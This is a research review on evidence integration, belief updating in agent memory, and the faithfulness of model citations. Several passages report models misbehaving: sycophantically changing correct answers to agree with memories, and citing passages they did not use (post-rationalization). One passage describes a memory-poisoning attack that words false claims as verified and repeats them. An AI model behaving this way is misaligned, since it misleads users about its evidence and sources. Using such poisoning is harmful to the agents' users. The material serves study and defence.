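Changing an answer when six others disagree can be reasonable, since their agreement could be real evidence, but models seem to give too little weight to what they already believed. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) compared models' answers to arithmetic problems before and after an outside source proposed an answer. A Bayesian reasoner would carry over its original log-odds with a weight of 1, but the nine models measured on this task had weights between 0.20 and 0.65.

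Suppose a model initially favours its own answer over a rival by 99 to 1, and a tool's report favours the rival by 9 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, the original answer stays ahead by 11 to 1. But if the initial odds get a weight of 0.4, they shrink to 99^0.4, or about 6 to 1, and the rival comes out ahead. A confidence value measured before the evidence arrives is therefore a poor guide to whether the model will keep its answer.

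### Three observations, or one observation three times

Bayes' rule also determines how much repeated observations should count. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an observer reports correctly 80% of the time whether the claim is true or false. A report that the claim is true is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 times as likely if the claim is true than if it is false, so it multiplies the odds by 4. Three independent reports that the claim is true multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, raising them from 1:1 to 64:1, which is a probability of 64/65, or about 0.985.

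If the second and third reports repeat the first, they would have appeared whether or not the claim was true, so each multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 0.8. Treating the copies as independent makes the chance of error look 13 times smaller than it is.

*Split the Labor* (2026) gives the general form of this rule: the log-odds from independent sources add up, and a discount applies within each group of dependent ones. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the discount for partly dependent reports. In their model, a source may be wrong, and each report from it may also garble what the source holds. Their reports were each 65% reliable. With 80% reliability, the same equations give these results for three agreeing reports:

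| Correlation between the reports' errors | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 64 to 1 | 0.985 |
| 0.3 | 9.1 to 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 5.6 to 1 | 0.85 |
| 1 (copies) | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |

Even a modest correlation between reports removes most of the apparent certainty. Shao and colleagues gave several models all the figures they needed, including the correlation. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matched the exact answers, but Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three perfect copies as about 2.9 separate reports. Telling the models to count each source once helped Haiku with copies. It made Opus and Sol less accurate when reports shared a source label but had independent errors, because they discarded real evidence.

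A memory system usually has no such figures. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same paper to check it. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that some models do much the same. They showed models false claims about invented people, either in one news report or in three identical reports from different outlets. Phi4, a 14-billion-parameter model, accepted 21% of the claims when shown one report and 90% when shown three. Adding a note that all three reports came from one wire story made no significant difference to phi4, but it reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate from 76% to 0%.

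In a sample of 200,000 news articles, Metales and colleagues linked 18.9% to a near-copy from another outlet. Their text-matching program found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had reworded. *Data Fusion* (2015) describes another way to detect copying, a Bayesian test in which agreement on false values raises the estimated probability that two sources are copying, since independent sources seldom make the same error.

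*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models give too much credit to several publications from one clinical trial even when they can identify the trial. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, found a similar problem with source reliability. Qwen3.8-27B picked out the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, but swapping the records of two disagreeing sources didn't change its choices. GPT-6 Sol recognized the better source every time and reversed its choice whenever the records were swapped. So putting a reliability value in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will use it.

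### Belief updating inside an agent's memory

A program can do this arithmetic outside the model. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, describes Nous, a memory that stores a probability for every candidate value of an attribute, such as a person's employer. When an observation of reliability *r* arrives, Nous multiplies the probability of the observed value by *r* and the probability of each of the other *n* − 1 values by (1 − *r*)/(*n* − 1). It then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With two candidate values and *r* = 0.8, this multiplies the odds of the observed value by 4, as in the example above.

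Singh first tested the updating on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. He replaced the updating with a rule that keeps only the latest value and compared this version with the full system on 385 questions from three conversations. The simple rule scored 72.5 and the full system 69.6 when a model judged the answers, and they scored 36.3 and 36.8 respectively on a stricter measure of word overlap. The updating had no benefit in this test, where people seldom contradicted themselves and Nous gave every observation the same reliability.

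Belief Memory's score on LoCoMo fell from 42.4 to 22.6 when Liao and colleagues removed its probabilities and deleted every conclusion except the most likely one. This seems to conflict with Singh's result, but Singh's simplified version could still list all the values it had seen. In a separate test, removing that list from Singh's full system lowered its score. Much of Belief Memory's loss may therefore come from removing the alternatives rather than the probabilities.

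Singh next built 60 scenarios in which statements about a changing fact contradict one another. A language model estimated each statement's reliability from its wording, giving confident statements 0.95 on average and hedged ones 0.23. In the four kinds of scenario meant to be realistic, the results were:

| Method | Correct current value |
|---|---|
| Updating with estimated reliability | 100% |
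| A language model that reads all the statements | 90% |
| Latest value | 67% |
| Most frequent value | 46% |

Singh designed four of the five kinds so that confident wording indicated truth. In the fifth, the true statements were hedged and the false ones confident, and the updating method scored 0%. The experiment shows that the arithmetic works when the reliabilities are right, but it doesn't show that wording is a good way to estimate them.

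An attacker can word a false claim so that it is rated as reliable. A false claim that a project's database had moved to MongoDB, phrased as confirmed and verified, received a reliability of 0.96. Singh therefore set the reliability *r* to the lower of the trust assigned to the channel and the estimate from the wording. In a simulation, four trusted observations established a belief, and up to 50 false ones then arrived through a channel with trust 0.2. The attack never succeeded against a memory with this cap. It succeeded every time against a memory that kept the latest value, and also against one that followed the majority once there were ten false observations.

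The protection arises because, with two candidate values, an observation of reliability 0.2 multiplies the odds of the value it reports by 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = ¼. Each false report therefore strengthens the belief it contradicts. But a true correction from a distrusted channel also lowers the odds of the correct value. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with trust 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%.

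The cap also depends on correct trust levels, which Singh assigned by hand. It fails when the attacker's channel has trust above about 0.55, because the update treats repetitions as independent and enough of them will overcome the cap. It also fails if a trusted tool passes on the attacker's text and the memory lists the tool as the source. Preventing this requires a record of where each piece of text originated, which Singh simulated but did not build.

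### What "accept above 0.8" gets wrong

None of the five numbers directly measures whether the item supports the claim. Source reliability helps in deciding whether to accept the item, but it doesn't show whether the claim follows from it. Answer probability and agreement describe the model's answer. If they are calibrated on similar questions, they are evidence that the answer is true, but they can be just as high when the memory is empty, for example when the model is asked for the capital of Portugal. Similarity can be high even when the item contradicts the claim, as with "Ana lives in Lisbon" and "Ana has never lived in Lisbon".

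A model's stated confidence can help show whether a memory item supports a claim if the system asks about that support. For example, it can ask "If item [1] is true, how likely is it that Ana lives in Lisbon?" rather than "How sure are you that Ana lives in Lisbon?", which is only about the claim. The resulting percentage would be useful if someone had tested its calibration on questions of that form.

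A rule that accepts everything above 0.8 ignores these differences. In Kim and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's average stated confidence was above 0.8 in every condition, including the one where a third of its answers were wrong. The rule would also reject a claim from one source at exactly 0.8, then accept the same claim at 0.985 after the system stored two copies of it and counted them as independent.

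A fixed threshold has problems even when the confidence values are perfectly calibrated. If ten independent items each have a probability of 0.9, all ten pass a threshold of 0.8, but the chance that they are all true is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so an answer that relies on all of them probably relies on at least one false item. The right threshold also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A threshold of 0.8 makes sense if accepting a false claim is four times as bad as rejecting a true one. That may be too strict for a restaurant recommendation and too lax for a drug allergy.

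A rule that discards every item with a confidence below 0.8 can also discard items that support a cautious answer. "Ana may like jazz" has a confidence of 0.4, which could be the probability that she likes jazz or the probability that the whole sentence, including "may", is true. On the first reading, the item gives the system good grounds for answering that Ana possibly likes jazz but probably doesn't, and the rule would remove those grounds.

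## Numbered citations: whether the cited item supports the claim and whether the model used it

A confidence value does not show which item an answer rests on. To find out, a developer can number the items in the prompt and tell the model to put the item's number after each claim, as in "Ana lives in Lisbon [1]". Researchers have partly automated checking whether the cited item supports the claim. Experiments on whether the model used the item are harder to interpret.

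### Citation recall and precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced a widely used way to score how well citations support an answer. Their benchmark, ALCE, gives a system a question and a large collection of 100-word passages. The system finds relevant passages, and the model writes an answer in which each sentence can cite up to three of them. An entailment model, a language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, then compares the answer with the passages. Its output, φ(premise, statement), is 1 if it judges that the premise entails the statement and 0 otherwise.

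For a statement *s* that cites a set of passages *C*:

- The citation recall of *s* is 1 if *C* is not empty and φ(all of *C* joined together, *s*) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
- A citation *c* is irrelevant if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1. In other words, *c* can't support the statement alone, and the other passages support it without *c*.
- The citation precision of *c* is 1 if the recall of *s* is 1 and *c* is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

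The score for an answer is the average recall of its statements and the average precision of its citations. Here is how an answer about Ana would score, if the entailment model accepts that someone who moved to Lisbon lives there:

| Statement | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|
| "Ana lives in Lisbon [1][2]" | 1 | [1]: 1, [2]: 0 |
| "Ana moved to Lisbon in 2024 and her sister is a nurse [1][3]" | 1 | [1]: 1, [3]: 1 |
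| "Ana's sister is a nurse in Lisbon [1][3]" | 0 | [1]: 0, [3]: 0 |
| "Lisbon is the capital of Portugal" | 0 | No citations |

Recall is 2/4 and precision is 3/6, so both are 50%. Item [2], which is about jazz, does not help support the first statement. Each item cited for the second statement supports half of it, so both are needed and both count toward precision.

Citation recall measures how much of an answer the cited items support, so a low score doesn't mean the model made up the rest. The fabrication about the nurse in Lisbon and the true statement about Portugal both get a recall of 0.

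The rule for irrelevant citations resembles a removal test, but it removes the passage from the entailment model's input, not from the prompt of the model that wrote the answer. It therefore can't show whether that model used the passage.

The rule also penalizes some reasonable citations. In an example from *ALiiCE* (2024), a sentence makes two claims, passage [3] supports both, and passage [4] supports only one. ALCE counts [4] as irrelevant, although a reader might well want a second source. ALiiCE splits sentences into single claims and scores the citations for each. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes another change since ALCE, the use of a large language model as the judge instead of a smaller entailment model.

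### How well models cite

In 2023, ChatGPT reached a citation recall of 73.6% and a precision of 72.5% on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. With the same number of passages, GPT-4 reached a recall of 68.5% and a precision of 75.6%. On ELI5, a set of questions about how and why things happen, about half of both models' answers lacked full support.

Gao and colleagues also had ChatGPT answer the ASQA questions without any passages. A program then attached the most similar passage to each sentence. The answers contained almost as many of the correct facts as those written with passages (38.3% against 40.4%), but citation recall fell to 26.7%. These citations were post-rationalization by design, since the passages could not have influenced the answers, and most of them failed the support test. A model that has the passages in its prompt can cite a better match for what it would have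 written anyway, and the citation then passes the test.

High support scores don't guarantee a useful answer. Gao and colleagues found that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by copying the top passage and citing it.

Newer models still add unsupported claims. The company Vectara runs a leaderboard on which models summarize a document in their prompt. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports that the leaderboard's hallucination rates for October 2026 were between 6.5% and 19.2% among the latest models from Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

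Research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations, have a harder task. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two benchmarks of these agents. In one, the linked page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI Deep Research and 94% from Claude with search. In the other, which used requests from Perplexity users, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The benchmarks use different tasks and scoring rules, so the gap between 94% and 65% doesn't measure a change over time.

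*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) reports that as agents searched more, the factual accuracy of their cited claims fell, while surface measures of citation quality stayed about the same. A reader who checks only that the links work and lead to pages on the right topic would miss the decline.

### How well checkers detect missing support

These scores are only as good as the checker that produces them. The usual test for checkers is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims paired with documents that either support them or don't. Its measure is balanced accuracy:

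balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected)

A checker that accepts everything scores 50%. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports 78.1% for a one-billion-parameter model trained to reason before giving a verdict, against 75.9% for GPT-4o. Without the reasoning, the small model scored 57.5%. *GauntletScore* reports that the six systems with the best overall averages score between 63.9% and 67.8% on the part of the benchmark that uses full-length articles.

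Such an average mixes easy errors with hard ones. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, separated them by corrupting real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs. Some corrupted citations named an unrelated case, some named a case cited nearby in the same document, and some kept the right case but changed the page number. Verma had fourteen model configurations judge whether the cited source supported the point, and gave them the paragraph and the source's text, or only the cited page if the citation named one. The ranges below show how many corrupted citations the models caught.

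| Corruption | Court opinions | Legal briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated case | 94.8–99.8% | 93.0–100% |
| Case cited nearby | 73.6–93.0% | Not tested |
| Wrong page of the right case | 36.5–60.6% | 51.5–82.7% |

When the models missed a wrong page, they had usually accepted it because it was on the right topic. More reasoning helped, but GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort still missed 40% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 18% in briefs. Some of these pages may have supported the point, since Verma assumed that a changed page number makes a citation wrong. Three legal analysts checked 23 citations from each set and agreed with the assumed labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Some citations may therefore be mislabelled, but too few to explain most of the misses on court opinions.

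Checkers also reject valid citations. On court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% of the citations to a wrong page and wrongly flagged 4.1% of the valid ones, while GPT-4o caught 60.6% and wrongly flagged 34.9%. If 100 of 1,000 citations pointed to the wrong page, Opus would flag about 37 bad citations and 37 valid ones at these rates, so half of its warnings would be false alarms and it would miss about 63 bad citations. GPT-4o would miss only 39 but raise 314 false alarms. When told to check that the cited page supported the claim, the models caught more errors but also raised more false alarms.

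Memory items resemble the hard cases in that a wrong index will usually point to something on the right topic, since most of the items in Ana's store are about Ana. But a memory item is often a single sentence, which is much easier to compare with a claim than a page of a judicial opinion.

### What a guaranteed pointer guarantees

Some interfaces prevent citations to nonexistent indices. Anthropic's *Citations* describes one for developers using its Claude models. The developer sends documents with a question, and the software splits the documents into sentences. Claude writes its citations in a fixed format, and the software turns each one into a location and copies out the text found there. If the documents are memory items, the developer can send each as its own block, which the software doesn't split.

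In the May 2026 version of this documentation, Anthropic described the citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". In notes to its sample code, Anthropic adds that the feature won't return a citation to any document or location that the developer didn't provide.

This also prevents invented quotations inside the citation, because the software copies the text from the source. Verma reproduces a court filing that correctly cites a real case, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, but attributes to it a sentence that is not in the opinion. With extracted text, the reader would see the actual passage beside the claim and could notice the mismatch.

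A valid pointer doesn't guarantee that the cited sentence supports the claim. For example, the pointer in "Ana's dog is called Rex [2]" is valid even though the cited sentence is about jazz. Anthropic reports that in its own evaluations the feature was significantly more likely than prompting alone to cite the most relevant quotes, but this average improvement doesn't guarantee that any one citation is relevant. A valid pointer also doesn't show that Claude used the cited sentence.

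A claim may also come without a citation. According to the November 2026 documentation, developers who extract values from a document should check that each field has both a value and a citation, because the interface guarantees neither. If the prompt asks only for JSON, the answer may contain few or no citations.

Claude reads the title and background notes that a developer can attach to a document, but it can't cite them. This could matter for memories in particular. If a memory system stored each item's date in these notes, Claude could answer a question from the date, but its citation could only point to the item's text, which might not contain the date.

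### Checking each part of an answer before replying

A system can also check for itself whether a cited item supports a claim before the user sees the answer. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does this for agents with long-term memories. The method is meant to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's opinions against the evidence.

Accurate memories can cause this too. In a test that used only correct and relevant memories, adding them to the prompt lowered the model's accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%. Of the answers that were right without the memory, 19.4% became wrong, and all of these changed to agree with the memory.

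In one of the paper's examples, the cited item is that the user is a cardiologist. This is a good reason to explain a new treatment guideline in technical terms, but not to recommend treatment A, which the user prefers, when the patient's results favour treatment B. So the system needs to check what the item is supposed to support, as well as whether it is true.

MemAdapter works in three stages:

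1. Before seeing the question, the model imagines different tasks in which each item might come up. It works out what the item could support in each, what it may influence, and what it can't justify.
2. The model reads the question and the available evidence, and writes an instruction for each item that limits how the answer may use it.
3. The model writes the answer together with an answer-support trace. For each major part of the answer, the trace records its role, its source and the instruction that applies. The model verifies that the source is present, that it supports this part, and that the use of memory stays within the instruction. It then revises or removes whatever fails.

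The trace might list item [1] as the source for "Ana lives in Lisbon", with a note that the item covers a move in 2024 and nothing later. The check should then change the sentence to "Ana moved to Lisbon in 2024".

Ning and colleagues tested the method with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on MemSyco-Bench, a set of tasks about using memory appropriately. With a simple similarity search as the memory system, average accuracy was 70.4% without the method, 85.2% with the first two stages, and 89.9% with all three. With another memory system, A-MEM, the third stage raised accuracy from 85.7% to 90.5%. The third stage also contains general instructions, such as to base factual claims on evidence, so the trace may not account for the whole gain. The benchmark grades only the answers, so we don't know how often the sources recorded in the traces were right.

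The method can also lower accuracy on tasks that call for personalization. With the stronger model GPT-5.6-sol and the similarity search, accuracy on these tasks fell from 75.7% to 70.7%, even though average accuracy rose from 85.4% to 88.6%. The model had apparently begun to use information about the user too rarely.

The trace provides limited evidence about an individual answer. The published algorithm goes through the answer part by part, but the published prompt has the model that writes the answer do this internally and return only the final text. Nobody outside can see the trace or confirm that the model carried out the check. If the system did output the trace, a separate checker could test whether the recorded sources support the answer. The trace would still be the model's own account of its sources, so it couldn't establish that the model had used them.

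### The planting test

Testing whether a model used a cited document requires changing what the model reads. Wallat and colleagues consider a citation faithful only if the cited document had a causal effect on the answer. No single test settles whether it did, so they derive two testable consequences. If the relevant information in the cited document changes, the model should write something else or reach the same statement in another way. If someone adds irrelevant text and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay where it was.

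They tested whether irrelevant text moves citations with Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to cite documents. With Cohere's prompt, the model first predicts which documents are relevant and which it should cite. It then writes the answer without citations, and finally writes it again with them. The experiment had four steps:

1. The model answered questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, using five passages from Wikipedia for each.
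2. The researchers took a short cited phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another document.
3. The model answered the question again with the altered document in the prompt.
4. The researchers checked whether the model now cited the altered document for that phrase.

When Wallat and colleagues planted the phrase in a randomly chosen document, the model cited that document in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The rate rose to 57% for documents that the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited, and to 55% for documents that it had cited for something else. They took these citations as signs of post-rationalization, because a bare phrase with no facts around it doesn't support anything.

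Their figure of up to 57% unfaithful citations is the rate at which the model cited one kind of planted document in an experiment designed to provoke the error. It does not measure how often citations in ordinary answers point to documents the model ignored. The rates also count only the answers in which the planted phrase appeared again.

### A control without planting

Editing a prompt can change an answer for reasons that have nothing to do with the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore added a control, in which the model gets the same prompt with the planted words taken out. They then subtract one rate from the other:

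attributable rate = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

P(cite | planted) is the share of claims for which the model cites the passage with the planted words, and P(cite | control) is the share for which it cites the same passage without them.

The test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model than Command R+, and required exactly one citation at the end of every sentence. The researchers planted four consecutive words from the claim, choosing the sequence with the most letters. To find the claim in the new answer, they picked the sentence that shared the most words with it and checked only that sentence's citation.

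In the Heath Ledger case, the question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and the planted words were "Heath Ledger plays the". The model gave the same answer both times, but its citation moved from passage [1], the article on Ledger, to passage [4], the cartoon summary.

For retrieved passages that the model had not cited, the control left the rates given earlier unchanged:

| Question set | Cited the passage after planting | Cited it without the planted words | Attributable rate |
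|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Natural Questions) | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 0 of 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 0 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 0 of 864 | 2.9% |

The zeros follow from the design. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and because the model always chose its most probable next word, it wrote the original answer again. The researchers had picked the passage because that answer did not cite it for the claim. Only the random passages needed a measured control, because swapping one in changes the prompt even without planted words. Models cited such a passage in 17 of 7,625 control cases.

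The control made a large difference for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan had selected these passages because the model cited them, so without the planted words it cited them in 100% of cases. With the planted words, it cited them somewhere in the new answer in 79% to 90% of cases. That range alone would suggest frequent post-rationalization, but subtracting the control rate gives an attributable rate between −10.4 and −21.1 percentage points. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only the citation on the matching sentence, the rate was positive again, from 10.6% to 19.7%, though only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

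The control doesn't explain why, for relevant passages without a citation, Wallat and colleagues found 57% and Khan and Bhuyan found at most 14.8%. In both experiments, removing the planted words from such a passage would restore the original prompt. The two experiments used different models, planted phrases and counting methods. Khan and Bhuyan counted every claim, including those whose planted words didn't reappear. They also found that those words appear in 60% to 74% of answers when nothing is planted, so their appearance is weak evidence that planting had an effect. The citation format probably matters too. Command R+ can cite several documents for one phrase, so it could add the planted document and keep the original, while Qwen had to choose one.

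Abbas and colleagues had a similar problem with the test in which they replaced a date throughout the passages. At first they edited the passages' text but not their titles, so a model could read the true date in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics" and the test would count its answer as coming from the weights. Correcting this cut the rate of answers attributed to the weights from 18.7% to 8.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The uncorrected rates had clustered between 12% and 22% across models and question sets, which the researchers had first taken for a stable finding.

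### Agents trained on correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan built the control to compare models, and in particular to find out whether training for correct answers improves citations. They tested three search agents (Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search) that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning. In this training, a program rewards the model when its final answer matches a reference. All four models got the same five passages for each question.

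The agents' citations moved about as often as the original model's did. On NQ, the rates were 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7%, against 14.0% before the training. Only one of the twelve comparisons across agents and question sets was statistically significant, and it showed a worse result after training, with R-Search's rate on RAGTruth 3.0 percentage points higher than the original model's. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points, so a large improvement is unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a small one.

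This result is plausible because the rewards don't depend on the citations, so an agent that gives the right answer with the wrong index still receives full reward. The comparison is limited, though, because the experiment prevented the agents from running their own searches, as they normally do. Search-R1 also replied "I don't know" to 42% of the NQ questions, compared with 30% for the original model, so the claims it did make may not be typical of its output.

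Khan and Bhuyan propose adding the planting test to training and penalizing the model whenever a citation moves to the passage with the planted words. This would probably make citations harder to move, but it might not make them more faithful, since a model could learn to ignore stray words at the end of a passage and still choose its citations after settling on an answer.

### What a moved citation proves

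When the citation changes but the answer stays the same, the index must depend on something other than the answer's source. Passage [1] still included the fact that Ledger played the Joker, which the cartoon summary still lacked. The original index is therefore ambiguous too, since the model might have cited [1] because it took the answer from that passage, or only because the wording of [1] was the best match.

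A citation can correctly name the model's source even if it moves when another item is edited. Suppose the model writes "Ana's sister works as a nurse [3]", and we then add the words "Ana's sister works as" to item [2], which is about jazz. If the model repeats the claim but now cites [2], the new citation is wrong. The weights contain nothing about Ana's sister, and item [2] still doesn't give her job, so unless the model guessed, it took "nurse" from item [3] both times. The original citation was therefore correct about the source, even though the model chooses citations unreliably. Answering and citing may be partly separate processes, and Abbas and colleagues mention a study of one 8-billion-parameter model that found them running in parallel.

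For the same reason, a moved citation is not evidence that an answer came from the weights. The model could probably have named the actor who played the Joker without the passages, but models often follow the passages even when they can answer correctly without them. Abbas and colleagues identified 220 claims for which Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right value without passages. When they changed the value in the passages, the model's answer followed the change for 191 of them.

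Both teams tested this model on QAMPARI. Planted words moved 9.1% of the citations, but the substitution test attributed only 2.4% of the claims (3 of 124) to the weights. Three cases are too few for a precise rate, and the test covers only claims that contain a number. Still, the gap suggests that many of the citations that moved belonged to claims the model had read in the passages. Settling the Ledger case would require replacing the actor's name in passage [1] and seeing whether the answer changed.

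Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from its weights should cite itself or leave the citation out. The models that Abbas and colleagues tested seldom did this. In about a quarter of its records, however, the largest one, Qwen2.5-14B, reported the altered value from the passages, gave its own value and objected to the source. This is almost as useful, because the reader learns that the passages and the model disagree, which a citation number alone can't show.

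Khan and Bhuyan themselves raise a more charitable interpretation of a moved citation. Their prompt told the model to answer only from the numbered passages, and after planting, the altered passage does contain the claim's words, so citing it could count as following instructions. They did not check any of the cases by hand to see how often this applies. The problem can be worse for memory items because the items and claims are so short. If a tester planted all four words of "Ana lives in Lisbon" in the jazz item, the item would state the claim in full, and citing it would be correct as far as support goes. So the planted words have to leave out the part of the claim that answers the question.

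A citation that doesn't change proves even less. Suppose the model takes Ledger's name from its weights and then looks for the passage whose meaning best fits the answer. It will cite the article on Ledger every time, despite four stray words in a cartoon summary, so it would pass the planting test on this question even though the article played no part in the answer.

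## Inside the model: how citations are produced and where knowledge comes from

Inserting words into a prompt shows whether a citation changes, but not how the model produced it. Researchers who have the model's weights can study this by changing its calculations partway through an answer.

Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and updates these lists in each of its 32 layers. Each layer has 32 attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the second mention of a name can use information from the first. Each layer also has a feed-forward network, or MLP, which updates each token's hidden state separately and seems to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. The numbers these parts produce while the model runs are called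 activations.

### How activation patching works

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another run with a slightly different prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one activation with the saved one.
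3. Measure how far the model's preference shifts from "Rome" to "Paris".
4. Repeat this for the other activations.

A large shift means the activation helps the model tell the two landmarks apart. Patching locates only the parts that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Parts that handle English grammar do much the same in both runs, so swapping their activations changes little. To find the parts that handle language, one would pair the Colosseum sentence with its Italian translation.

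The direction of copying also matters. Suppose a model cites a document only if part A finds the right name in it and part B finds the right relation. The "clean" run has a suitable document and the "corrupted" run has an unsuitable one. Copying A's clean activation into the corrupted run, which researchers call denoising, tests whether that activation is sufficient for a citation. Here it doesn't produce one, because B still fails. Copying A's corrupted activation into the clean run, called noising, tests whether the clean activation is necessary, and here it removes the citation. If either part were enough on its own, denoising A would produce the citation and noising A would not remove it.

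Some models also have backup heads that take over when another head fails. Patching can therefore make an important head look minor. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

### From a matching name to a citation

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, applied this method to citations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran single-fact questions from the PopQA dataset twice each, once with a supporting document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda," and once with a distractor, a sentence of the same form about something else. They instructed the model to cite the document as [1] if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

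After giving the answer, the model either opens a bracket to start a citation or ends the sentence with a full stop. It chooses by computing a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Van Dort and Heuss subtracted the full stop's logit from the bracket's and compared this difference across three runs:

score = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 4 with the supporting document, −2 with the distractor and 1 after denoising, the score is (1 + 2) ÷ (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch has closed half the gap. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends logit differences partly because they can also reveal parts of the model that work against the behaviour.

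First, an MLP in the earliest layer changes the hidden state of "Uganda" in the document. The model then passes this information to "Uganda" in the question. Patching the activation at this one word in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation. Because the question is identical in both runs, the activation must contain information about the document. Van Dort and Heuss interpret it as a mark that the document has already mentioned the name.

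Many heads and MLPs between layers 10 and 20 contribute. Restoring a single head typically closed 10% to 30% of the gap, but corrupting one could have a much larger effect. Corrupting L15H8 (head 8 in layer 15) removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, measured by the logit difference rather than the number of citations. In the example above, losing 60% of the gap would leave a difference of 0.4, so the model would still narrowly prefer to cite. We would expect corrupting a head to have a larger effect than restoring one if the model cites only when several conditions hold at once.

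The choice between adding a citation and ending the sentence occurs at the last token of the answer. There, parts of the model such as head 13 in layer 24 raise the citation bracket's logit relative to the full stop's. The score uses only the difference between the two logits, so it can't show whether these parts raise the bracket's logit or lower the full stop's.

Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing relies heavily on shallow cues, especially the same name appearing in the document and the question. Their distractors limit this conclusion because they change the subject but keep the same kind of relation. For a question about Uganda's capital, a distractor might give the capital of another country. Any part of the model that checks whether the document is about capitals would do the same in both runs, so patching would miss it. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would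 show whether the name alone is enough for the model to cite it.

Models also find answers by matching words. *HeadMem* (2026) identifies attention heads that look up the question's tokens in a long prompt. Disabling 16 of them lowered a Llama model's score on a retrieval test from 82.5 to 54.4. A citation that depends on a matching name may therefore depend on the same search that found the answer.

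### Turning citations up and down

Van Dort and Heuss tested whether they had found the right parts by multiplying the outputs of those parts by a constant. A factor of 1.2 recovered over 90% of the missing citations to relevant documents and hardly affected the answers. A factor of 0.6 suppressed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents with a small loss of accuracy, though 13 cases are too few for a precise rate.

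Increasing a single factor applied to all the PopQA questions produced more correct citations but also slightly more spurious ones, and decreasing it reduced both. These parts therefore seem to control how readily the model cites, rather than detect which citations it should make.

They then used the same parts, without further adjustment, on 6,808 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several documents. Citations counted as correct only if the model cited every necessary document and no others. With a factor of 1.2, the share of correct cases rose from 0.1% to 2.4%, so almost 98% still failed. The test also missed some citations in the wrong format, such as "from Document 1".

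### Whether citing depends on answering

Van Dort and Heuss found that the hidden state of the answer ("Kampala") was not among the most decisive for the citation. It should have been decisive if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it. They infer that the citation and the answer can come from parallel processes, which would make post-rationalization possible.

The evidence for this is indirect. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace the parts that produce the answer, so the amount of overlap is unknown. They also report a cluster of effects at the answer's final tokens, so the answer's hidden state does matter to some extent. And if the model writes "Kampala" in both runs, once from the document and once from its weights, the two hidden states may be so similar that swapping them has little effect, whatever their role.

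The study also covers only one model, and the patching used short facts, one document at a time, and a single sentence template. Patching identifies which parts of the model matter but not how they connect. Finding the connections would take a finer method called path patching. The scores are averages over many examples, so they don't show whether any particular citation is faithful.

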